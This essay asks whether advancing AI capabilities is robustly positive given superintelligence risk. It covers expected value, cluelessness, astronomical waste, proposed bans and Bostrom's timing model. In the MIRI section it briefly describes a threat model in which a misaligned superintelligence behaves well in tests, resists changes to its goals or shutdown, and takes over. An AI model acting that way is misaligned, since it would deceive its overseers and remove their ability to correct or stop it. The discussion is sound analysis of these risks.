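# Is Advancing AI Capabilities Robustly Positive Given the Risks of Superintelligence?

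## What it means for a capability advance to be robustly positive

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and companies spend most of their effort on making AI systems more capable. A capability advance is any work that enables AI systems to do more or makes such systems arrive sooner. Examples include a better training algorithm, a larger data centre, a new body of training data, or an investment that pays for any of these. Such work could eventually lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use nearly the same definition in their paper on superintelligence and national security, and report that AI researchers now anticipate it.

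Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Many people expect that if developers build a superintelligence and fail to align it, the result will be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a July 2014 talk at Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained the second possibility informally by saying that humanity might survive, gain access to the resources of space, and then fail to use them for anything good.

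The same advance in AI capabilities may bring closer both a cure for cancer and a machine that nobody can control. An advance is robustly positive if it is good on balance across the plausible range of assumptions about AI, ethics and politics.

People who disagree about AI progress are often answering different questions: whether humanity should ever build superintelligence, how fast it should get there, and whether one person's, company's or government's contribution does good given what everyone else will do anyway. A person can, without contradiction, want superintelligence, want it later than it is likely to come, and still think that a particular company does good by joining the race.

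Even the most pessimistic writers distinguish between whether to build superintelligence and how soon. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a global ban on advanced AI, under a treaty of unlimited duration. Yet Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after some presumably very long delay.

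It is also hard to judge whether a marginal contribution is positive. In the 2014 talk, Bostrom imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that nobody has to type in addresses one by one. This takes almost no effort and makes everyone's day a little better. But apart from a tiny boost to economic growth, its main effect on the world might be that AI arrives slightly sooner, in which case the secretary may have made the world worse in expectation. The contributor's replaceability also matters. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's notes on the last chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, explains that a person who solves a mathematical question mostly makes the answer arrive earlier and frees somebody else to do something different. Likewise, an engineer's contribution to AI is the difference between the world with that engineer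 in the job and the world with the next candidate in it.

### Robustness and expected value

People usually judge an act with uncertain results by its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a capability advance is worth +10 if alignment is easy and −20 if it is hard. At a 70 percent chance that alignment is easy, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1, so the advance looks worth making. At 60 percent it is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and the advance looks like a mistake. The break-even point is two thirds. Few people could say with confidence whether their estimate should be 60 or 70 percent, so the advance is not robustly positive for anyone, even those whose estimate gives it a positive expected value.

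An act worth +2 whether alignment is easy or hard is robustly positive. Someone who puts the chance of easy alignment at 90 percent will still prefer the capability advance, which has an expected value of +7 at that probability. Robustness depends on whether an act's value stays positive, so a robustly positive act may have only a small value.

The −20 is as open to dispute as the probability. If the loss were only −10, the advance would break even at a 50 percent chance of easy alignment. If the loss were −1,000, to count everyone who might have lived in the far future, the advance would need a chance above 99 percent. Two people who agree on all the technical facts can therefore still disagree about whether the advance is positive.

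In his 2014 book, Bostrom recommended work of "robustly positive value", which *Superintelligence 29* defines as good in many scenarios and on many moral views. Two participants in that reading group objected, asking why a lack of robustness should matter if an act has the higher expected value. One suspected that the advice reflected ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds as such, which is usually a poor guide to decisions. The other thought it conflicted with ordinary consequentialism (the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results) unless Bostrom meant it as a rule of thumb.

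The objection holds against anyone who really knows that the figure is 70 percent. But the participant who raised ambiguity aversion also gave the best defence of preferring robust projects. If people tend to overestimate the benefits of their own projects and underestimate the harms, they will overrate projects whose value is fragile, and a preference for robust ones corrects for this. A company assessing its own next model has good reason to worry about this bias. On this reading, robustness is compatible with expected value, because it is a check on whether a calculated +1 can be trusted.

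### Crucial considerations

Probabilities and values are not the only things that can shift. A new argument can turn the whole verdict over. Bostrom's illustration was a hiker who is working out how much water to pour away to lighten the load, and then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. All the careful adjustments of course were beside the point. Bostrom called a discovery of this kind a crucial consideration: one that, once taken into account, would overturn a conclusion about what to do. A series of them pointing in alternating directions is a deliberation ladder. The talk's longest example concerned public funding for nanotechnology, and drew partly on Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*:

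1. Fund it, because medicine, manufacturing and clean energy would benefit.
2. Do not fund it, because it could also produce new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Fund it, because somebody will develop it sooner or later, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will do it.
4. Do not fund it, because the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare.
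5. Fund it, because nobody prepares seriously until a large project is under way. A project that starts early starts from a lower base and takes longer, which leaves more time for preparation.
6. Oppose the funding, because superintelligence could remove the dangers of nanotechnology and nanotechnology could not remove those of superintelligence, so superintelligence had better come first.
7. Do not oppose it, because opposition would alienate the scientists, and a small group can do more good by persuading them to add safeguards.

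The sixth rung depends on Bostrom's conjecture that unless civilisation collapses, people will eventually develop every generally useful technology, so they can choose only the order. Bostrom remarked that the template fits other technologies with large benefits and dangers, and most of the rungs still apply if AI replaces nanotechnology. The third is the familiar argument about less careful rivals, and the fourth is the usual reply that a leader who speeds up leaves itself less time. Someone who stops at either rung may feel sure of the answer, but there is no reason to think that even the seventh rung is the last.

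Bostrom thought well-meaning reasoning was most prone to such reversals when people try to do the most good for everyone, including people in the distant future. Billions of people have learned from trying to live a decent ordinary life, but nobody has comparable experience of steering a civilisation over millions of years. As a remedy, Bostrom suggested borrowing a method from chess programs. They can't calculate every line to the end of the game, so they look some number of moves ahead and then score the position by rough measures such as material and the safety of the king. Bostrom wanted similar measures for the world's position. He started with a rule of thumb, to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, and under it set more concrete intermediate goals, which he called signposts.

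A signpost is useful only if we can tell whether a given act moves us towards it and have strong reason to be confident that moving towards it is good. "Maximise expected value" fails the first condition. "Maximise the number of people in this room" is easy to follow, but we have no assurance that following it does any good.

Bostrom's best guess in the talk was that slower progress in computer hardware would be better. Faster computers would probably bring AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare, and might let people build it by brute force, with less understanding of what they were doing. He thought AI itself should come "a little bit slower" than it was likely to by default. He also thought the leading project should have a long lead, ideally of many years, so that it could slow down near the end and add safety measures. He wanted work on controlling AI to go faster. Slowing AI while speeding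 up this work follows the principle of differential technological development, which is to speed up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. Bostrom found it very difficult to tell whether economic growth would be good or bad on balance, though many people would consider it obviously good.

Bostrom did not present this argument as conclusive, and he said that if humanity were about to destroy itself by some other means, the conclusion would reverse and it might be right to try "the AI wildcard" as soon as possible. His guesses are also twelve years old. Still, the talk is an early attempt to apply the robustness test to capability advances, and they did not pass, even though Bostrom thought that the best possible future would contain superintelligence. Building up civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely did look robustly desirable to him, though he conceded that a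 further consideration might show this to be wrong.

### Cluelessness

If one more argument can always overturn the verdict, perhaps nothing is robustly positive. Philosophers call this worry cluelessness. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes a harmless kind from a troubling one.

Greaves calls the harmless kind of uncertainty about long-run effects "simple cluelessness." When someone helps an old lady across the road, they delay other people by a few seconds. This changes which children those people conceive, and the effects spread over the centuries until they far outweigh the help itself. But for every story in which helping her leads to an extra dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which failing to help her does. One should give the two stories equal probability, so these effects cancel in expectation.

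Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to think each of two acts would have systematically better long-run effects than the other, and no clear way to weigh those reasons. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Because these arguments are not symmetrical, we can't justify assuming that they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), a discussion note, argues that Greaves's division between simple and complex cluelessness fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves allows.

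A capability advance fits the complex pattern well, since it may help people defeat disease and manage other global dangers but may also leave less time to solve alignment. Greaves suggests representing this kind of uncertainty with a set of probabilities rather than a single one. In the worked example, someone who cannot choose between 60 and 70 percent has a range of expected values from −2 to +1. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) examines a permissive principle for such cases, the maximality rule, which allows an act unless some alternative does better on every probability in the set. The rule then allows both making the advance and not making it, and considering the consequences gives no further help. For the advance to be robustly positive in the strictest sense, every probability in the set would have to give a positive expected value. A range from 75 to 90 percent would meet this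 standard, with expected values from +2.5 to +7.

Requiring an advance to be robustly positive may be too strict. Greaves is unsure how far to take the worry about decisions that have good arguments on both sides and no agreed scale for weighing them. Going to war, raising taxes, choosing a degree and giving up caffeine are all decisions of this kind. Most of us make a sensible judgment about them and act on it, and someone paralysed by all of them seems to be suffering from a pathology.

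Magnus Vinding's essay *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) objects that under the maximality rule a single outlying probability can eliminate a clear preference, and proposes degrees of preference instead. One version divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' value ranges by the sum of half the widths of those ranges. If the chance of easy alignment is between 65 and 90 percent, the advance is worth between −0.5 and +7, and doing nothing is worth 0. The slightly negative end of the range prevents a unanimous preference for the advance, but the score is 3.25 ÷ 3.75, or about +0.87, which is strongly favourable.

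The essay shared second place in a competition for critiques of cluelessness on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible. In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report that none of the three judges had significantly changed their minds after 76 entries. One judge, Jesse Clifton, doubted that anyone could say where the set of reasonable probabilities begins and ends. If no one can, even a graded score has no firm basis. Commenting on another entry, Clifton gave the example that continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be the best option on one probability distribution and terrible on another, under which it would be better to leave and push for a pause.

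Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, instead develop rules for setting aside the consequences we are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. These rules may preserve the case for bednets, whose near-term benefit is well established. They probably help less with AI, where the main harm in dispute could kill people now alive, so the uncertainty is not confined to the far future.

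There is also a case for keeping the test demanding. In a 2020 talk, Greaves imagined two donors who each make a bold guess about population. One spends a fifth of their salary on increasing it, the other spends a fifth on decreasing it, and their efforts cancel out. They would have done better to find a third project that both could support. Someone funding faster AI and someone campaigning to slow it down are in much the same position.

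A reasonable standard probably requires more than a best guess that an advance is positive, but less than showing that it is positive under every conceivable assumption, which hardly any policy could meet. The test should be whether the advance remains positive under corrections that an informed person would consider fairly likely, and a shift from 70 to 60 percent is surely one of those. An advance that fails this test may still be a sensible gamble, but its supporters then have to defend it as one.

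### State risk, step risk and two moral views

Much of the disagreement over whether a capability advance is good or bad is about how much harm waiting does, which depends on the kind of risk involved. A state risk grows with the time spent in a condition, as the chance of a fire does for someone living in a house with faulty wiring. A step risk comes from making a transition, such as crossing a busy road. Standing on the kerb for longer doesn't make the crossing more dangerous, and it makes it safer only if the traffic thins out.

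The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk*, which credits the distinction to Bostrom, gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state risk and AI as perhaps the clearest step risk. Bostrom's 2026 paper illustrates both with a patient who has severe heart disease. Each month without surgery carries some chance of death, which is the state risk, and the operation carries a larger chance all at once, which is the step risk. A better surgeon might be available next year, but the patient could die before then. For AI, the risk of delaying surgery corresponds to the background hazard, which is the yearly chance of loss from causes other than AI before anyone builds superintelligence.

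In 2014 Bostrom judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the step risk of AI. *Superintelligence 27*, the same reading group's notes on an earlier chapter, records an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers see no trace of other civilisations, so almost nothing must get past some step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space. If that step is still ahead of humanity, runaway AI is unlikely to be the cause, because an AI that spread through space would be as visible as its makers. Some other danger, arriving before superintelligence, would then be worse than it looks, and waiting would be riskier than Bostrom supposed. The argument is speculative. The hard step may lie in the past, and as one participant replied, an AI could destroy its makers without colonising anything. But the argument is a good example of a crucial consideration, since it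 would favour speed for reasons unrelated to how AI works.

What counts as a loss depends on one's ethical view. The person-affecting view judges outcomes by how they affect people who already exist. On this view, the deaths of people now alive matter a great deal, and a delay that deprives some of them of the benefits of superintelligence is a serious harm. The impersonal view counts the welfare of all possible future people. Existential risk then becomes the main concern, and even a very long delay can be justified if it makes a good future more likely, as Bostrom concludes in his astronomical waste argument.

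*Superintelligence 27* reports that more computer hardware looks bad on the impersonal view, while the person-affecting view favours speed. The notes add that the person-affecting view also gives reason for caution once ordinary medicine offers people now alive a fair chance of much longer lives, because they would then have a great deal to lose from a catastrophe. Bostrom's 2026 paper adopts the person-affecting view throughout. In the online discussion of it, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not argue that this view is correct, or that it is the one to endorse all things considered.

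## The case that faster AI progress fails the test

Many people who worry about superintelligence think that capability advances do harm, or at least that nobody can tell whether they do good. Their argument has four premises:

1. Capability work brings superintelligence nearer.
2. Developers may not have solved alignment by the time it arrives.
3. If they have not, the resulting catastrophe would be permanent.
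4. The gain from superintelligence arriving sooner is small beside that loss.

The first premise is the least disputed, and it has become stronger now that AI systems contribute to AI research. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

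Together the premises support a weak conclusion, that it is uncertain whether capability work does more good than harm. Anyone who accepts them has to allow that an advance might bring on a catastrophe that more time would have prevented, and that possibility is enough for the advance to fail the test of being robustly positive.

The strong conclusion is that capability work is harmful on balance. It needs a fifth premise, that superintelligence would be safer if it came later. This could be false, because alignment researchers may learn little until they have more capable systems to study. Waiting would then postpone the danger without reducing it.

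### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gave the fourth premise its best-known defence. The paper begins with what looks like an argument for the opposite side. Stars are burning now, and nobody is using most of their energy. An advanced civilisation could use it to support worthwhile lives, so every year of delay before such a civilisation spreads through space has a cost. Bostrom estimates the cost for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own:

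1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. Computers powered by a single star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second.
3. Simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds and the whole supercluster 10³⁸.
4. Each century of delay therefore forgoes about 10³⁸ lives, or 10²⁹ every second.

Even if computers could not run minds, the loss would exceed ten trillion lives per second, assuming each star supported ten billion biological humans. Bostrom also mentions a much higher published estimate, of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but sets it aside because it assumes that a civilisation could use all the wasted energy.

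Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian, who wants to maximise total welfare, should always put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, even though the argument so far seems to favour the fastest possible progress. People today can hasten or delay technology by years or decades at most, while a civilisation that destroys itself loses its whole future, which could last billions of years, as galaxies do. Bostrom calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The figure is roughly what you get if the usable future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable, since one percent of a billion years is 10 million. By the same reckoning, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by one in a hundred million.

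The exchange rate depends on counting welfare equally whenever it occurs. Bostrom thinks the conclusion can hold with some discounting of the future, but it can't hold with much. If welfare counts for 1 percent less with each year before it occurs, a one-year delay costs about 1 percent of the total, and a percentage point of risk is worth roughly one year of waiting instead of 10 million. Utilitarians commonly reject this kind of discounting, though others may not.

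The exchange rate also depends on the impersonal view. Bostrom accepts that the trade-off is much closer on a person-affecting one.

*Astronomical Waste* is about technology in general. It shows how much delay a given reduction in risk would be worth, but leaves open whether delaying technology would reduce risk at all.

### Why past progress is a poor guide

In *On progress and prosperity*, Christiano (2014), an AI alignment researcher, agrees that technological and economic progress has made life better for centuries, but rejects the common reply that more of it should therefore be good. He argues that progress has gone together with better lives because better technology improves life at the time and helps people develop the next round of technology. The gains pass from one period to the next for as long as growth continues.

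Growth must eventually slow to almost nothing. Christiano illustrates this with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. If the economy grew at even a hundredth of its present rate for a hundredth of the sun's remaining lifetime, each atom in the galaxy would have to become vastly more valuable than all of modern society. People who live after that slowdown will be equally rich whether their ancestors' economy grew quickly or slowly. If someone had magically replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant to live in, and then the same events would have followed a hundred years early.

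In the post, Christiano describes faster AI progress as a huge benefit to the present generation and admits that slower growth would hurt people alive today and their children and grandchildren. He claims only that the distant future depends much less on the overall pace of progress than on whether people's ability to solve problems grows faster than their ability to create them.

The timing of some dangers, such as asteroids, doesn't depend on human progress, and a more advanced civilisation would be better prepared for them. Christiano put the combined risk from asteroids and hostile aliens at less than 0.01 percent a year and considered it too small to matter. A commenter on the post replied that this could add up to about 10 percent over a thousand years, which is hardly negligible.

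The commenter has a point. At Bostrom's exchange rate, 0.01 percentage points of risk is worth 100,000 years of delay, so on the impersonal view even a tiny yearly hazard matters far more than the lives forgone by waiting. But the risk from AI could be much larger. On this view, delaying superintelligence by a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than that year's background hazard. If natural disasters were the only background hazard, a reduction of slightly more than 0.01 percentage points would be enough. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics make the required reduction larger. Christiano would answer that progress also brings forward most man-made dangers, so hurrying does not avoid them. But nuclear weapons already exist, and their danger does build up while we wait.

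Bostrom and Christiano make a good case that faster progress in itself adds very little value to the far future. If they are right, whether a capability advance is good or bad overall depends almost entirely on how it affects risk.

### Proposals for a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares think they know how faster AI progress affects risk. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied alignment for two decades. MIRI's essay *The Problem*, written mainly by their colleague Rob Bensinger and reviewed by both of them, makes much the same case as their book.

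The essay begins with how developers make AI systems, which is by running an automated training process that rewards certain behaviour rather than by writing in goals directly. The resulting goals may match the developers' intentions only loosely. The essay compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which served that purpose until people invented junk food.

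More resources and more control help with almost any goal, so a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to stop people from changing those goals or switching it off. It could behave well in tests until it had an opportunity to take over. Engineers usually learn by failing and trying again, but the first serious failure with a superintelligence might kill everyone.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. They also reject the argument that responsible people should build superintelligence before irresponsible people do. They think nobody would control it, so it would kill everyone, including whoever built it.

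A figure above 90 percent requires confidence that every step will hold for systems that nobody has yet built. The analogy with evolution doesn't justify that much confidence, because developers can inspect and retrain a model in ways that evolution never could with humans. But people can support a ban with far less confidence, and many do. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a Statement on Superintelligence that called for a prohibition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, cites the statement and drafts a treaty to carry out such a prohibition. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a national law, which they summarise on a single page in *The Ban Artificial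 Superintelligence Act*.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book and MIRI's essay (2025) | Progress towards superintelligence anywhere in the world | No fixed limit, possibly generations | A way to align superintelligence, and at minimum a scientific consensus that building it would not destroy humanity |
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Development of superintelligence | No fixed limit | Broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support |
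| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues (November 2025) | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Potentially decades | The ability to develop it without catastrophic risk |
| Bill by Sanders and Casar (September 2026) | Superintelligence, and for a time the development of other advanced AI | Ban permanent, pause temporary | For the pause, a working federal regulator with rules and reviews; for the ban, nothing short of a new law |

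The draft agreement is the most detailed of these on what would be banned. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations. People could still use existing AI systems, but anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

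A limit on computing power would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations. The agreement therefore also restricts some research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI capabilities and the United States' lead, burden industry, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist. The United States and China would lead the coalition and verify each other's compliance, which raises the separate question of whether states would keep such an agreement.

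### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Sanders's office points out in the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to halt or pause development if their technology outran their safeguards. It accuses the companies of taking no meaningful steps to keep those promises and presents the bill as a way to hold them to their word.

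The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department put safety rules in force. Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

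The ban covers more than its name suggests. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a much lower bar than greatly exceeding the best humans at virtually everything. The bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to deceive humans or to automate AI research. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the sponsors themselves say today's models can automate research, which means the bill would ban AI that companies are developing now.

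Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Other supporters of regulation think the bill goes too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone.

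Marcus distinguishes a pause from a permanent ban, and the four premises support only a ban that ends when superintelligence becomes safe. The second premise says that developers may not have solved alignment in time, and if they did solve it, the case for holding back would be much weaker. A permanent ban needs another reason, such as a belief that humans should never share the world with minds more capable than their own, or that no government could be trusted to decide when the danger had passed.

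The bill has not become law and will lapse in early January 2027 unless it passes before then. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has repeatedly described AI as a race that America must win. In November Casar proposed that the next Congress prioritize a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Casar thought this version might attract some Republican support.

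### Would misaligned AI waste the future?

Bostrom's argument applies most simply to a disaster, such as an asteroid strike, that leaves no intelligent life behind. Matthew Barnett, who writes on the ethics and economics of AI, objects that an AI takeover is different because the AIs would remain. They might spread through space and build their own civilisation, and if they were sentient or had preferences that mattered morally, a utilitarian would have to count their welfare.

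Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay relies on an unstated preference for the human species and so is not really utilitarian. Every generation of humans dies and is replaced by another, and we do not regard this as the end of all value. Barnett says replacement by AIs would be terrible for the people it killed, but if we focus on people alive now, we also have to count those who would die waiting for medicine that AI could provide.

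Bostrom's wording gives the objection some support. *Astronomical Waste* defines an existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include AIs, and its larger estimate of lost lives consists of minds simulated on computers. But someone who wants humans to stay in control doesn't have to want a future of only biological humans. People who had solved alignment could still decide to create enormous numbers of happy artificial minds. The relevant comparison is between a future that people have had some chance to choose and one that follows from whatever goals a failed training process produced.

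Barnett's critics question whether the second kind of future would be worth much. An AI can be very good at achieving goals without having any experiences, and we don't know whether having goals in that sense is enough to matter morally. Even sentient AIs might fill the universe with things that nobody, on reflection, would value. Human generations disagree, but they share genes and a culture, and critics expect a misaligned AI to have much less in common with us. Barnett replies that training on human data would shape AIs too, and that their civilisation could as easily be better than ours as worse.

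If a future under misaligned AIs would be worth 90 percent as much as one under human control, a takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value, and avoiding one percentage point of takeover risk would still be worth a million years of delay. The objection therefore defeats the utilitarian case for delay only if the AI future would be almost exactly as good as the human one, or better.

Barnett doesn't claim to have shown this, only that evidence is missing on both sides and that people who favour delay on utilitarian grounds should provide some. This is a fair challenge to the strong conclusion. It doesn't undermine the weak one, because uncertainty about the value of an AI civilisation is one more reason to be unsure whether hastening it would be good. The challenge therefore doesn't support the claim that capability advances are robustly positive.

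Most people are not utilitarians, and can object to human extinction without calculating the welfare of whatever comes afterwards. Barnett doubts that the survival of the species matters to them as much as they think, and offers a thought experiment with two options. In the first, everyone alive enjoys a hundred years of utopia, then dies painlessly and is replaced by sentient aliens. In the second, everyone alive suffers through two hellish years, then dies in pain and is replaced by new humans. Barnett suspects that most people would choose the first. They probably would, but only the first option benefits people who are alive now. The choice shows that people care a great deal about their own lives, which is also a reason not to want an AI to kill them.

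### How high does the risk need to be?

On the impersonal view, the argument for a ban needs only a modest probability of catastrophe, though its supporters often cite high ones. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent and a ten-year delay would halve it. The delay would lower existential risk by half a percentage point, which by Bostrom's estimate is worth a delay of five million years.

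Scher and colleagues also make an argument that needs only a modest probability of extinction and doesn't rely on the far future. They cite surveys in which many experts put that probability at around 10 percent, and argue that accepting such a risk would be wholly inconsistent with how governments treat other dangers. The nuclear industry, for example, takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The comparison is persuasive about the size of the risk, but it leaves out that an aligned superintelligence might bring much larger benefits than another nuclear power station, such as cures for most diseases.

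People who give little or no weight to future generations need a higher estimate of the risk from AI before they support delay. Barnett works through a case that counts only people alive today, in which the risk is 2 percent and a ten-year pause would cut it to 1 percent. About 68 million people would die in each year of the pause. Barnett assumes that AI would have prevented all of these deaths from the first day, which strongly favors speed. The pause would then lead to the deaths of 680 million people, or 8.3 percent of the world's population, to lower everyone's risk of death from AI by one percentage point. On the same assumptions, a 10 percent risk would justify the pause only if the pause removed more than four fifths of it, while removing a sixth of a 50 percent risk would be enough.

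The harm from a small capability advance depends on how much the risk falls with each extra year before superintelligence, so a very high risk estimate does not necessarily make the advance look worse. If the risk is 20 percent and falls by two percentage points a year, an advance that brings superintelligence forward by one year adds two points. If the risk is 95 percent and falls by a tenth of a point a year, the same advance adds only a tenth of a point. MIRI's view is closer to the second case. In its essay, MIRI suggests that alignment could take several generations of researchers and doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would find a solution. For people that pessimistic, an extra year is valuable mainly because it gives governments time to agree on a ban.

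## The case for building superintelligence sooner

Waiting for safer AI means that more people die before superintelligence could help them. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and illness, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent nearly all of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom weighs the deaths from waiting against the risk from AI. The paper surprised some readers who knew Bostrom for the astronomical waste argument, which can justify delays of millions of years. Here, Bostrom counts only people alive today, and for them the best delay is often a few months or years, and sometimes none at all.

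Several writers have compared developing superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that people who refuse to play roulette are safe, but people will still die of old age if they forgo superintelligence. He prefers the comparison with a heart patient who will die without a risky operation. He responds to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by arguing that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

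The paper deals mostly with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. Bostrom draws no sharp line between AGI and superintelligence, and for simplicity he treats the transition as a single launch on one date.

### The 97 percent threshold

Suppose that without superintelligence people would live another 40 years on average. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73. Suppose also that superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the level for a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that risk, people would live another 1,400 years or so on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

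If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, expected remaining life after the launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The general condition allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length:

x < 1 − (q0 · m1) / (q1 · m0)

- m0 is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, here 1/40.
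- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, here 1/1,400.
- q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after the launch.

At a constant death rate m, the average remaining life is 1/m years. Never launching is therefore worth q0/m0 quality-adjusted years, and launching is worth (1 − x) · q1/m1. The condition holds when launching is worth more. If life after the launch is twice as good as now, the threshold rises to 98.6 percent.

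The threshold is this high mostly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the expected 40, perhaps because ageing proved untreatable, the threshold would fall to 33 percent. It would rise to 67 percent if life were also twice as good.

Under the assumptions of Bostrom's simple model, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if the risk of it killing everyone is below 97 percent. In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter compared this to killing 97 percent of humanity for certain and giving the remaining 3 percent 1,400 years each. Almost nobody would accept that offer, although the average lifespan is the same. Bostrom replied that he had meant the model to show only the effect on life expectancy, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology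 go ahead, and that people care about unequal outcomes as well as averages. His reply is fair, but it also means that we can't decide how much risk to accept from life expectancy alone.

### How long to wait

Developers can delay launching superintelligence without giving it up, and a delay may be worthwhile if researchers make AI safer each year. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year. At 10 percent a year, a risk of 20 percent falls to 18 percent after one year and 16.2 percent after two. But people keep dying during the delay, so the time to launch is when another year's deaths would do more harm than another year's safety work would prevent.

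When the starting risk is low, launching at once is usually best. The best wait is longest when the risk is high and safety progress is slow but steady. It is shorter when progress is very fast, because researchers soon finish the safety work, and when there is hardly any progress, because waiting achieves little. With no progress at all, launching immediately is best in the basic model even at a risk of 95 percent, but at 99 percent it is best never to launch.

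Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time, keeping each change as he adds the next. The table gives the best waiting time in four of his cases.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | None | 14.3 years |
| Future discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
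| Life after launch also twice as good | None | 6.7 years | None | 27.1 years |
| People also averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for only about 5 percent of a year now, which removes most of the value of a very long life. On Bostrom's figures, the 1,400 years shrink to about 33 discounted years and the ordinary 40 to about 18. Launching at once then beats never launching only if the risk is below 44 percent.

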